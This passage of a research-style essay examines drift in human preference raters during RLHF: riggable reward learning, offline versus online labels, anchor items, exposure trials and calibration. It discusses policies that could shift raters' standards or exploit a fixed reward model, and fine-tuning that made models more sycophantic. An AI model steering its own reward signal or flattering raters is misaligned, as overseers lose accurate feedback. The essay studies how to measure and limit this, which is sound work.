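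Some raters may use a language model to choose between responses. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a finding that 34% of participants on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for online studies, reported using language models to answer open-ended questions. The share among preference raters could be lower, because choosing between two responses takes less effort than writing an answer. If a rater asks the deployed model which response is better, the model influences the label directly, without changing the rater's standards.

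Outside exposure doesn't affect labels that people gave before the model's release. It matters for the next batch, even if the developer hires new raters, because they may have been using the model too.

### Closing the loop or slowing it

Suppose reading the latest policy's outputs leads raters to put 5% more weight on confident tone each time a developer refreshes the labels. After n refreshes, the weight is 1.05ⁿ times the original. After a year, that is about 1.80 times with monthly refreshes and about 1.16 times with three refreshes. If the developer never refreshes the labels, they continue to reflect the original weight, even if the raters' preferences change.

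In the earlier tone example, the weight on tone starts at 0.2 and the confident answer wins about 43% of comparisons. After a year of monthly refreshes, the weight is 0.36 and the confident answer wins about 46%. After a year with only three refreshes, the weight is 0.23 and the confident answer still wins about 43%. Raters start to prefer the confident answer once the weight passes 0.5, which takes 19 refreshes, or about a year and a half with monthly refreshes and more than six years with three a year.

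A delay of several years could be valuable because the developer would have more time to notice the change, and might replace the product or the training method before it mattered. But if nobody intervenes, a slower loop eventually produces the same change, whereas a loop that never refreshes its labels produces none.

The 5% figure is only an illustration. Growth at a constant rate can't continue forever, and raters who tired of the tone would shift the other way. The calculation also assumes that the shift depends on the number of refreshes. If it depends on how long raters have been reading the model's outputs, refreshing less often helps much less. At 5% a month, raters who go four months between refreshes shift by about 22% each time, and after a year the weight is still 1.80 times the original, the same as with monthly refreshes.

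The more accurate assumption probably depends on where raters see the policy's outputs. Raters who see them only while labeling will read fewer of them if there are fewer labeling rounds, but if raters also use the deployed model every day, their standards can keep changing between rounds.

### Uninfluenceable labels can still be biased

An uninfluenceable learning process can still learn the wrong reward function, because the definitions concern only whether the agent can affect what it learns. For example, a process that always returned the reward function "longer is better" would be uninfluenceable, since no policy could change it, but it would be a poor guide to quality. Similarly, in the parents example, both parents might recommend banking to a child who would have made a much better doctor.

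The PRISM ratings are a more realistic case. The people who gave them had never seen the models that Kirk and colleagues later trained on them, so those models could not have influenced the ratings. Fine-tuning still made the models more sycophantic, more verbose and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user, because the ratings already favored these traits. Kirk and colleagues note that people reward these traits in short evaluations and that the long-term effects could be harmful.

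Raters' preferences can also change when the outputs come from a fixed source. If people spend four months comparing a frozen model's mostly confident answers, they may get used to the tone or tire of it, just as they would with a policy that changes every week. Using a fixed source only prevents the new policy from controlling the direction of the shift.

*Moral Change or Noise?* shows how much people's judgments can vary when no AI chooses the items. Participants repeatedly decided which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The researchers drew most of the patients' characteristics at random from the same ranges in every session, and repeated six comparisons throughout. The 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, over up to two weeks, changed their answer to a repeated comparison 6–20% of the time on average, and did so more often when the comparison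 was harder.

Some of this was random inconsistency, but apparently not all of it. The researchers fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session, and these models agreed less with one another as the time between sessions increased. Some participants came to rely on fewer characteristics. For people whose answers and fitted models were both unstable, predictions also became less accurate over time. The study had no comparison group that skipped the middle sessions, so it can't show whether answering the questions caused the change. But raters' judgments can change even when they are kept away from a policy.

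A developer could reduce how much raters adapt to the model's outputs by collecting one short batch from people who each label only a few pairs. These raters would still bring whatever standards they already had. Long experience might also make raters better at spotting mistakes, so labels the model can't influence aren't necessarily better.

### Where the definitions fit RLHF badly

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the agent acts for a fixed number of steps and that the reward function it has learned by the end determines how well it performed. An RLHF project has no fixed last step. Each round optimizes a policy against the current reward model, and the developer may never evaluate the first round's outputs with the tenth round's reward model. Whether a project counts as riggable can therefore depend on which round someone treats as the last.

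They also assume that the agent knows the prior probability of each environment. The child in their example always learns in the same way, and only the prior determines whether the process is riggable. For raters, the prior would have to include the probability that reading a given style for a given time changes their standards. Nobody knows that probability, so a developer can't prove that a pipeline is unriggable by inspecting its code. Two people could disagree about whether the same ordinary on-policy pipeline is riggable because one expects raters to adapt and the other is sure they never change.

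The theorem about sacrificing reward concerns an agent that takes its own learning process into account when planning. To give the agents in the grid this ability, their training included many episodes in which asking a parent changed the reward. An RLHF policy normally trains against a reward model that stays fixed throughout the run. Such a policy is closer to a design in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, where an agent always optimizes its current reward function and acts as if that function will never change. The paper shows that, under certain assumptions, such an agent has no reason to influence later versions of the function. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) similarly proposes training an agent not to use changes in people's preferences as a means to an end.

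A pipeline is riggable if some policies lead to a different expected reward than others. Training won't necessarily find the policies that benefit, so a pipeline can be riggable without its policy learning to rig it.

The mathematics also describes learning as assigning probabilities to reward functions, whereas a neural reward model usually gives each response a single score that depends on the comparisons in its training data. A policy can affect those comparisons without changing any rater's standards, and the process is riggable by definition whenever different policies lead to different fitted rewards on average.

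The definitions therefore don't separate rater drift from a composition effect, so a test that finds a pipeline riggable won't show which one is responsible. If a frozen model writes the responses to a fixed set of prompts, the policy can't cause a composition effect, nor can it cause rater drift through the labeling work. But this gives up fresh comparisons of the policy's own outputs, which on-policy collection is meant to provide.

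Making a learning process uninfluenceable also makes it less flexible. Armstrong and colleagues expect that if people can modify a learning process while it is running, it will almost certainly be riggable. For example, Meta changed its guidelines on emojis in response to the policy's own outputs. A strictly uninfluenceable pipeline would have needed a rule about emojis before anyone knew there would be a problem.

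## What is lost when the comparison data is fixed

Training moves the policy toward responses unlike those the raters compared, so keeping raters away from the policy's outputs leaves the reward model with few relevant labels, even if the raters' standards never change. If the raters would have become better judges during the project, the developer loses that improvement too.

### Early comparisons of fresh and fixed labels

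In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. People compared one- to two-second clips of the agents' behavior, and a reward model learned from their choices while the agents trained. When the researchers instead gathered all the comparisons at the start, the agents did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves.

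Christiano and colleagues explained that the agent's behavior changes during training, so early comparisons capture only part of the true reward. For this test, they generated the labels from the true reward instead of asking people. The whole loss therefore came from having no labels on later behavior, not from changes in raters' standards. The loss is probably smaller for a language model that can already follow instructions, since the early Atari clips came from agents that hadn't learned anything yet.

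Two years later, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) made the same comparison using GPT-2 and human raters. In the offline version, people judged only the original model's outputs. In the online version, they also judged the current policy's outputs, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times during training. The two versions did equally well at continuing stories in a cheerful or descriptive style. In the summarization tasks, raters preferred the online model's summary for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles.

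The summarization result is noisy. On the Reddit posts, a model trained with 60,000 labels lost to one trained with 30,000 about 60% of the time. The judges also came from the same labeling company as the raters who labeled the training data. Ziegler and colleagues called this "perilous" because such an evaluation shows only that a model has learned to satisfy those raters.

The researchers' online models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and raters preferred their summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news. Copying usually keeps a summary accurate, and the researchers suspected that some raters checked for copying as a shortcut for judging accuracy. The shortcut would have saved more time as the policy copied more, so the policy may have encouraged raters to use it, but the researchers didn't test this. When they read the summaries themselves,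 they found that the offline model's were often inaccurate, so the online model's advantage probably didn't come only from this shortcut.

In 2022, Bai and colleagues found that crowdworkers clearly preferred Anthropic's online models to models trained only on the earlier data. But the online models also had about 20% more data and better training settings, so the researchers trained two more models with identical settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. One used only comparisons from the initial model, and the other used equal parts from all three stages of the project, including the RLHF policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the model trained on the mixture.

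This rules out the amount of data as the explanation, but not a change in the raters. Bai and colleagues say their pool of workers changed during the project and probably improved, so the later comparisons may have had better labels. Some workers who judged the final models may also have spent weeks talking to earlier online models. If they had come to like the online models' style, they could have preferred the final online model even if its answers were no better. Judges who had never used either model would have given a fairer comparison.

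### Fresh outputs with a fixed judge

Recent experiments mostly compare offline and online training without collecting new human labels. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 models with DPO and varied how often they updated the copy of the model that wrote the responses. An existing reward model ranked the responses to chat prompts, and a program checked the answers to math problems.

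| When the model writing the responses was updated | Win rate on a chat benchmark | Accuracy on a math benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO training | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| Never (offline) | 53.2% | 53.7% |
| Every 10 training steps | 81.6% | 57.2% |
| Every training step (online) | 83.1% | 58.7% |

Fresh outputs helped a lot on chat and somewhat on math, and a short delay did little harm. No rater read these outputs, so the policy could not change a rater's standards. If the result holds more widely, a developer can get much of the benefit of on-policy data without exposing raters to the policy.

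The chat result may overstate the benefit, though. The reward model scored long answers higher, and the online policies learned to write longer ones. Lanchantin and colleagues adjusted for length when choosing which version of each model to test, and the benchmark adjusts for it too. But another language model judged the benchmark answers, and it may have shared other biases with the reward model. The delays in the experiment were far shorter than the weeks between rounds of human labeling, so it doesn't show that monthly updates would work as well as continuous ones.

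Other results suggest that fresh outputs reduce the number of labels needed. *LIONs* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) started with a small model trained on 10,000 offline comparisons, which scored 12.7 on a chat benchmark. Training it on another 10,000 comparisons of its own outputs raised the score to 14.6, close to the 14.9 of a model trained on 100,000 offline comparisons. The fresh comparisons gave no advantage on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests. An AI judge labeled the fresh comparisons, so this experiment also did not measure any effect on human raters.

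*Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (2025) tests a method that needs only 58% as many annotations as online DPO. In a human evaluation, the method's responses beat those of a GPT-4o model on 48% of prompts, compared with 34% for the weakest alternative. But the evaluation used only 50 prompts, so the difference is seven responses.

Developers use fixed human data mainly because new labels are slow and expensive to collect. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) notes this and warns that fixed data can reinforce bad behavior in the model that wrote the responses. Ziegler and colleagues, who collected labels continuously, found that their system was hard to debug and that some of a poor rater's labels had already been used in training by the time they identified the rater. They recommended collecting labels in batches, as most developers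 now do.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) mixes existing datasets with comparisons of responses that the model wrote in one batch before training. Even if people label that batch, the trained policy can't influence their judgments.

### When online training does worse

Sampling new responses during training doesn't always help when the reward model that judges them is fixed. In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) trained language models on comparisons of the models' own responses in several languages, using an existing reward model to choose the better ones. On a set of Danish tasks, offline DPO improved a 9-billion-parameter model's score by about 0.6 points. With online DPO, the score stayed within 0.2 points of its starting value and varied more from step to step.

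Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a feedback loop in which the policy keeps learning from a reward model's scores of the policy's own changing outputs, which amplifies the reward model's biases. Offline training avoids the loop because the reward model scores the responses only once, before the policy can adapt to it. They didn't test this explanation directly, and they call the result suggestive because it covers only one language and one online method. The online version also chose from 16 responses per prompt instead of 64, which could have made its comparisons less informative.

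The model gained up to 3.6 points when trained on its own responses. When trained on a smaller model's responses, it gained at most 1.7 points in any language and often gained nothing or got slightly worse. In this experiment, the benefit came from using the model's own responses, and updating them during training didn't add to it.

Lanchantin and colleagues also used an existing reward model, but their online models did much better than the offline one. The two studies differ in their models, tasks and training settings, so it isn't clear why the results disagree. One possibility is that training for higher reward model scores helps less on the Danish tasks, which cover skills such as reading comprehension and knowledge, than on a chat benchmark.

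If the policy learns to exploit a fixed judge, developers usually have people label the new outputs, but those people may then adapt to the policy. In simulations by Wolf and colleagues, the policy's true quality collapsed in the first round once the policy had moved far from its starting point, to a KL divergence of about 200. In later rounds, with new labels from a rater that never changes, quality stayed well above this collapsed level even at high divergences.

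Most of the improvement in these simulations came within three rounds. If the same were true with human raters, a developer could stop collecting after a few rounds with little loss to the reward model, and would avoid exposing the raters to the policy any further. But the simulations used similar prompts throughout, whereas real products change. The reward models for Meta's AI characters quickly went out of date, so production systems may always need new labels.

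### Frozen labels preserve old mistakes

Fixed data also preserves the raters' mistakes. Bai and colleagues didn't expect their raters to do much fact-checking, and the raters often preferred responses with web links that didn't work. A reward model trained on those choices will keep rewarding such links, even if the raters later start checking whether links work.

Suppose raters compare two similar answers, one of which contains an invented citation. At first they choose that answer 60% of the time because it looks better supported. After a few weeks they learn to check citations and choose it only 20% of the time. Suppose also that the reference model gives the two answers equally often and the penalty coefficient is 0.1, as in earlier examples.

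| Labels used to fit the reward model | Score lead of the answer with the invented citation | Its share under the ideal policy |
|---|---|---|
| First weeks only | 0.41 | 98% |
| Equal numbers from both periods | −0.41 | 2% |
| Later weeks only | −1.39 | almost 0% |

Frozen labels give almost the worst possible result here. If the raters had instead started out checking citations and later stopped, the calculation would be the same, but the frozen labels would be the better ones. So the developer can't tell from the labels alone whether new data corrects a mistake or adds one.

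Some mistakes in comparison data become visible only after a developer trains a policy on it. Anthropic's early RLHF policies often gave exaggerated responses to sensitive questions, such as recommending therapy to anyone who expressed displeasure. In the harmlessness data, workers had tried to provoke bad behavior and chosen the more harmful of two responses. The model could learn from this data what to avoid, but the data contained few examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request. Bai and colleagues partly fixed this by training on more helpfulness prompts, and planned to ask future workers to choose the best response instead, which they couldn't have done with a single fixed dataset.

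Raters, too, may learn from seeing the new policy's failures. The practitioners whose criteria drifted while they graded outputs were partly responding to kinds of error they hadn't anticipated. Raters who see only a frozen model's outputs might never encounter a failure that appears later in training, such as invented evidence. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) notes that online comparisons reveal ranking errors that fixed ones can hide, but cover only what the model produces. If the policy never writes a concise answer, raters can't learn from it how useful one would be.

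### Changing raters' choices on purpose

Developers can teach raters without relying on the policy's outputs. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change how people compare two options so that their choices would better fit the model of human preferences used by a learning algorithm.

Participants compared short paths taken by a delivery vehicle on a grid. They first learned the scoring rules, which included losing a point for each move, gaining one for each coin, and gaining 50 for reaching the destination. Someone can judge such a path in at least two ways. One is its partial return, meaning the points earned along the path itself. The other is its regret, meaning how many points its moves lose compared with the best possible play:

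regret = Σ (V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t, a_t))

Here V*(s_t) is the most reward the vehicle could still get from its position at step t, and Q*(s_t, a_t) is the most it could still get after making move a_t.

For example, suppose the vehicle starts ten moves from its destination, so the most it can earn is 40 points. Path A makes three moves away from the destination and collects a coin, and path B makes three moves toward it. Path A earns −2 points and path B earns −3, so someone who goes by partial return prefers A. But the vehicle is 13 moves away after A and seven away after B, so the best possible total is 35 points with A and 40 with B. Path A has a regret of 5 and path B has none, so someone who goes by regret strongly prefers B.

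The researchers randomly assigned people to groups and tried three ways of influencing them. They displayed the partial return or regret of each path, trained people to calculate it, or changed the wording of the question. The control question in the wording experiment was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage people to use partial return, they asked which path had "better immediate outcomes", and for regret, which one reflected "better decision-making". They then fitted a reward function to each group's choices and checked how often it led to nearly optimal play.

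| Intervention | Target | People in the group | Did choices move toward the target? | Was the learned reward better than the control group's? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the number | Partial return | 39 | Yes | Yes |
| Displaying the number | Regret | 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Partial return | 10 | Yes | No, worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a different game | Partial return | 10 | Yes | Yes |
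| Training, then a different game | Regret | 10 | No | Yes |
| New wording | Partial return | 9 | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| New wording | Regret | 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

Showing people the number isn't practical in real RLHF because it requires knowing the true reward. But short training had a clear effect, and even a few words in the question could make a difference. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the training in regret didn't carry over to a different game because calculating regret tired people out.

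Interventions that changed people's choices as intended didn't always improve the reward model. People trained to use partial return did so, yet their choices produced a worse reward function than the control group's. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of recovering a reward function from partial returns. In a different game, training in regret had no measurable effect on people's choices, but the learned reward still improved. The groups were small, and the researchers judged the learned rewards from graphs without a statistical test, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

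In one intervention, the researchers used a version of the game where tunnels moved the vehicle to random places, and asked people which path they would "prefer to start with". The researchers wanted people to consider both the points earned and where the vehicle ended up, including any luck with the tunnels. The wording didn't significantly move choices toward those criteria, but it unintentionally moved them toward regret.

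These experiments show that explicit instruction or a new question can quickly change how people compare options, but not that reading a model's outputs has the same effect. Most language model raters also compare single responses, where the difference between partial return and regret largely disappears. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect their methods to be most useful for training models on longer tasks.

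### Telling learning from corruption

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they aimed to change how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. That distinction is easy to draw in a game with a known scoring system, but nobody can observe the reward function of a rater comparing two essays. A more practical test is whether a change in a rater's standards brings their labels closer to what the developer wants them to measure (rater learning) or takes them further away (rater corruption).

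It helps to know whether anyone chose a change in what raters reward. The researchers chose the targets in their experiments, and a developer who rewrites the rating guidelines also decides what raters should reward. Nobody makes that decision when raters get used to a policy's tone. The developer also knows when a deliberate change happened, and can therefore separate the labels from before and after it.

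But a deliberate change can still be bad. A company could train raters to favor flattering answers because flattery keeps customers. The experiment with the tunnels also shows that people can choose an intervention without choosing its effect. Raters can learn something useful without anyone planning it, as when they encounter a fake citation and start checking the others. A developer that accepted only planned changes would lose this kind of learning.

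Whether the rater would endorse the change also matters. Most raters would presumably be glad to learn how to spot invented citations, and few would agree in advance to favor confident answers just because they had read thousands of them. But a rater who has come to like the confident tone may approve of the change afterwards. This is the problem of normative ambiguity again: asking only afterwards can favor whichever standard the rater has already adopted.

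Raters may also be unreliable at reporting their own standards, since people in Wu's experiment rarely noticed when their choices had been swapped. It would be better to tell raters about a possible change before the project and ask whether they would want it. Even then, they might reject a change they would later be right to value, such as learning that long answers they had admired were mostly padding.

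Accuracy on checkable items is more objective evidence. A developer can test whether raters identify broken links, false claims or faulty programs better than they did at the start. The test should also include answers without errors, because raters who simply become more suspicious will catch more errors too. Suppose a rater initially flags 50% of invented citations and 10% of real ones. The table shows two ways the rater could come to catch 80% of the invented ones.

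| Rater's state | Invented citations flagged | Real citations flagged | Ability to tell them apart (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 10% | 1.28 |
| After learning to check | 80% | 10% | 2.12 |
| After becoming more suspicious | 80% | 33% | 1.28 |

Only the rater who learned to check citations has become better at telling real ones from false ones. The suspicious rater misses fewer errors but raises more false alarms. That might be worthwhile if missed errors do much more harm than false alarms, but it would also train the reward model to penalize real citations.

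Checkable items can't show whether an answer should sound confident or contain a joke. A rater could get better at spotting invented citations while becoming too fond of a confident tone, and their new labels would reflect both changes. Fixed data would exclude both. The developer has to decide which standard the labels should represent for tone and other matters of taste, and a rater's better accuracy on citations is no evidence that their new taste is the right one.

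## Measuring and limiting rater drift in on-policy collection

When labels change during an on-policy project, the outputs, the raters or both may have changed. To separate these causes, a developer has to hold one constant, for example by showing raters old pairs again or by bringing in people who haven't read the policy's outputs. The developer has to plan this before the first batch, because it can't collect raters' first-week judgments later.

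### Showing raters the same pairs again

Anchor items are fixed comparisons that a developer shows to raters repeatedly. Because the responses stay the same, a consistent change in the labels must come from the raters.

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of antithesis in research papers, included a small test of this kind. Two annotators each labeled 80 hidden repeats and matched their earlier labels on 61 and 67 of them. One annotator moved three items into the "annoying" category and four out of it, and the other moved two in and none out, so neither showed significant drift. But the second annotator called 10.0% of the 2026 items annoying in the second batch, up from 5.6% in the first, and two changed labels are too few to tell whether the annotator or the items caused the increase. Anchors therefore work best in large numbers and on pairs that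 divide raters fairly evenly.

A poor choice of anchors can make raters seem to drift when they haven't. Exam organizations often have raters rescore old answers, with equal numbers from each original score. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025) simulated this practice in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* and found that the usual tests gave far too many false alarms. The same thing can happen with preference pairs. If raters choose the confident answer 30% of the time on every pair throughout the project, a developer might pick 100 pairs where the first rater chose the confident answer and 100 where the first rater didn't. The confident answer starts with 50% of the choices on these anchors but gets about 30% when anyone judges them again, which looks like a 20-point drop.

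Donoghue and Sgammato propose collecting a second set of scores during the first period and comparing the later scores with those. In the example, both would be about 30%. With this correction, false alarms averaged about 2% or less in their simulations.

Raters may also recognize an anchor and repeat their earlier answer, which would hide a real change. A developer can avoid this by showing the anchor to a different random subset of raters each time. The comparison then measures the average shift across the pool rather than any one rater's shift, and differences between raters make it noisier.

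### Checking anchors without raising false alarms

A developer who checks the anchors every day will eventually see a significant result by chance. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) studied this problem with AI judges, which can change without notice when a provider updates the model. An ordinary significance test, repeated after every new anchor score, raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams where nothing had changed.

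Li's alternative works like a running bet. Suppose raters initially chose the confident answer on half the anchors. The developer starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.1 whenever a rater chooses the confident answer and by 0.9 otherwise, and treats a stake of 40 as a sign of drift. If the rate is still 50%, the stake doesn't grow on average, and it has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever reaching 40. A second bet with the multipliers swapped detects drift in the other direction. With both bets running, the total risk of a false alarm is at most 5%, however often the developer checks.

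If the rate rises to 55%, the stake grows by about 0.5% per label and takes roughly 740 anchor labels to reach 40. With one anchor in every 20 comparisons, that requires almost 15,000 comparisons. Anthropic's team collected about 22,000 on its RLHF policies over five weeks, so this test would probably have detected a five-point shift, but only if it happened early. Labels from the same few raters would also be less informative than the calculation assumes.

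In Li's experiments, the method detected a silent change of judge in all 60 runs and never attributed it to a change in the system under test. The case for using it with human raters is weaker. Li could get an exact baseline by scoring every anchor with the original judge, whereas a human baseline comes from a sample of noisy choices. Li could also treat a change in the judge and a change in the system as separate explanations, because the system couldn't affect the judge. In RLHF, reading the policy's outputs may itself change the raters. The anchors can show that the raters have changed, but not why.

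### Fresh raters and exposure logs

People new to the project can judge old and new pairs alongside the experienced raters. The table shows how often each group might choose the confident answer.

| Who judges, and when | First-week pairs | Fifth-week pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Project raters, first week | 43% | Not yet written |
| Project raters, fifth week | 52% | 60% |
| Fresh raters, fifth week | 43% | 51% |

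Ordinary project data would show only a 17-point rise, from 43% to 60%. The fresh raters choose the confident answer 8 points more often on the new pairs than on the old ones, which is the composition effect. The project raters choose it 9 points more often than the fresh raters on each set of pairs, which is the drift.

This assumes that the two groups would have judged alike without the project. A developer can make that more likely by hiring everyone at the start and holding back a random subset. The fresh raters will still have less practice, so some of the 9 points could come from skills that months of any labeling work would have taught. The fresh raters may also have used the deployed model at home, in which case the comparison would miss drift that both groups share.

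A log of what each rater has read allows a finer comparison. For each label, it would record the rater, the time, the guidelines in force, which model versions wrote the responses, and how many outputs from each version the rater had already seen. If there is no such log, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest using timestamps to estimate session length and breaks, and looking for sudden changes in labels when a vendor changes its policy or a developer changes the rubric or the model.

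They also say that their hypothesis would be weaker if the drift disappeared after controlling for topic, model version and rubric. That is reasonable for stress, their main concern, but controlling for model version could hide an effect of the policy itself. If all raters start in the same week and see the same versions, their exposure increases in step with the model version, and no statistical adjustment can separate the two effects. Staggered start dates help because raters with different histories then judge the same version on the same day.

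### A randomized exposure trial

Random assignment would show much more clearly whether a policy's outputs cause rater drift. A developer could recruit raters from one vendor and randomly assign each one to outputs from one of two policies, such as the current policy and a frozen instruction-tuned model. Both groups would work for the same number of weeks with the same prompts, guidelines and feedback, then label the same set of pairs without knowing it was a test. Exposure to AI outside work would be similar in both groups on average, so it might dilute the effect but shouldn't create a difference between them.

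The hidden pairs should differ in traits that distinguish the two policies, such as how confident they sound. If raters who read the more confident policy choose confident answers more often than the other group does, their standards have moved toward that policy's style. If they choose confident answers less often, they have tired of the style. Some pairs should include known errors, so that the developer can also see whether either group has become better at spotting mistakes.

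For a comparison of two proportions, the usual formula for the number of independent labels per group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here 1.96 corresponds to a 5% false-alarm rate and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Detecting a move from 50% to 55% takes about 1,560 labels per group.

But labels from one person aren't independent. With 40 labels per rater and a within-rater correlation of 0.05, the correction that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply to clusters of raters gives 1 + 39 × 0.05 = 2.95. Each group then needs about 4,600 labels, from some 115 raters. More labels per rater would help only up to a point. With m labels each, the number of raters per group is about

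78 + 1,482 / m

so a group of fewer than 78 raters is too small however long they work. Ten raters per group, roughly the size of Anthropic's core workforce split in two, could reliably detect only a difference of about 14 points. The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption. At 0.1, the trial would need about 190 raters per group.

Detecting a one-point shift, as small as the one Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla found for political views, would take about 2,900 raters per group. A realistic trial therefore couldn't rule out small shifts that strong optimization might still amplify. Having all raters label a different hidden set before the trial would help, because the developer could then adjust for each rater's initial taste.

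The developer could extend the trial by retesting both groups after a few weeks away to see whether the shift lasts. The developer could also fit a separate reward model to each group's labels on the hidden pairs and compare how the two models score new responses. A difference in scores would show that the change in raters affects the reward a policy optimizes.

### Fatigue, practice and new guidelines

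Raters can also change because they are tired. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) examined CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which 2,571 online workers each sorted 200 small images into ten classes. Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of the session for 18 workers. Nine of them had passed the dataset's attention checks, so those checks wouldn't have removed them. Harder images can't explain the drops, because other workers stayed accurate on the same images.

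Individual workers' accuracy curves differ. One worker was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. Another dropped to about 15% accuracy partway through and then recovered. A third improved at first, presumably with practice, and declined later. Such large drops affected fewer than 1% of workers, but comparing long answers for a full day may be more tiring than sorting 200 images. Mou and colleagues cite an earlier study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning.

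Fatigue should mostly make choices more random, which moves the rate at which raters choose either answer toward 50% regardless of the responses. A new preference for confident answers would raise the rate at which raters choose them, even on pairs where the confident answer was already the favorite. Fatigue should also ease after a break. A developer can schedule anchors at the same time of day in every round to limit differences in fatigue, and include some pairs with one clearly better answer. Raters who start getting those pairs wrong are probably tired or careless.

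Even with random assignment, raters whose policy writes longer answers may be more tired by the end of the day, so both groups should take the hidden test after a rest. New guidelines are easier to handle in a trial, since both groups can receive them on the same day. In ordinary project data, the developer needs anchors from just before and just after the change. Otherwise, the effect of a new emoji rule could be mistaken for raters slowly losing patience with emojis.

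### Auditing a model from outside

Outsiders rarely have access to raters or their logs. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit that needs only a model's outputs. It uses 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral information, and the border between emotional support and a safety refusal. The auditor samples at least five responses to each prompt, with and without a system prompt. Software then measures features such as how soon a response validates the user's feelings, how much it hedges, and how often it redirects the user to professional help.

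The audit looks for signs that strained raters rewarded immediate emotional validation. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions:

- The longer raters are exposed to such content, the more they prefer unconditional validation.
- The pattern in model outputs is strongest on prompts about trauma and loneliness, and weakest on neutral ones.
- Models from different rater pools and working conditions differ most on emotional prompts.
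- Affected models validate more and redirect less when a user is in distress.
- On ambiguous safety prompts, affected models offer support more often than a formulaic refusal.

Only the first prediction concerns raters directly, and testing it requires the developer's private records. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that even with those records, a causal claim would need a study design that separates exposure from changes in the task. The other predictions could come true for many reasons, including a company deliberately making its model warmer.

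Their planned pilot compares three stages of the open model Tulu 3: after instruction tuning, after DPO, and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. GPT-4o supplied the preference ratings for the newly generated DPO pairs, so a change at that stage wouldn't show what human raters had experienced. The pilot tests whether the measurements are reliable and whether they differ between kinds of prompt. An audit for drift toward a policy's style could use similar methods, with prompts where that style matters and prompts where it doesn't. But an auditor couldn't tell from outputs alone whether raters' standards had changed or the raters had liked the style from the start.

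### Keeping raters calibrated

Exam organizations and clinical researchers have dealt with drifting raters for decades, mostly through regular practice on shared examples. *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test* (Wendler, Glazer and Cline, 2019) describes calibration as a way to keep raters from changing how they interpret and use established criteria. In a psychosis study, *The impact of Duration of Untreated Psychosis on functioning*, raters repeated a reliability exercise after every 20 new subjects at each site. In *Therapeutic adherence and competence scales for Developmentally Adapted Cognitive Processing Therapy*, two raters compared and discussed every fifth video but kept their ratings independent by leaving the original scores unchanged.

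Blind double rating can also expose drift in one person. In *Good role models?*, a study of how parents brush their teeth, a second observer coded ten random videos without seeing the first observer's codes, which revealed that one observer had drifted. Double rating works less well if all the raters drift together, which could happen if discussion spreads a new standard through the group. Comparing ratings with fixed examples avoids this problem, as long as the agreed answers come from outside the current pool of raters.

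Good procedures may keep the effect of rater drift small. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that essay raters became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others over the years. The cumulative effect on students' scores was less than one point, on tests with score ranges of 432 to 582 points. Essay raters have detailed rubrics, though, and nothing optimizes the essays against their judgments. The evidence from clinical trials is less reassuring. *Audio-digital recordings for surveillance in clinical trials of major depressive disorder* cites a review of 63 papers, few of which reported how reliable the ratings were during the study.

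For preference raters, the closest equivalent is a set of feedback items with known answers, where half the items contain an error such as an invented citation. As Epping and colleagues found with blood cells, balanced feedback can offset some of the tendency to miss rare errors. This feedback takes rater time, requires verifiable answers, and may make raters wrongly flag more good citations. On matters of taste, such as how confident a response should sound, an official answer would only teach raters the developer's preference.

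### Limiting what each rater reads

Rotating raters limits each person's exposure to the model. If raters' standards shift steadily over a 12-week project, the average label reflects half of the full 12-week shift. Replacing all raters every three weeks reduces that to an eighth. But rotation helps little if most of the shift happens in the first few days, or if replacements already use the model at home. It also removes experienced raters and adds training costs.

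A change of raters can distort the results. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied 2,611 recordings of an AI agent that conducts job interviews. One reviewer scored every batch, and a second, who joined in May, scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower. The raw average therefore stayed almost flat from March to August, even though the adjusted scores rose by 0.53 standard deviations. Without overlapping reviewers, the company could have concluded that the agent had not improved.

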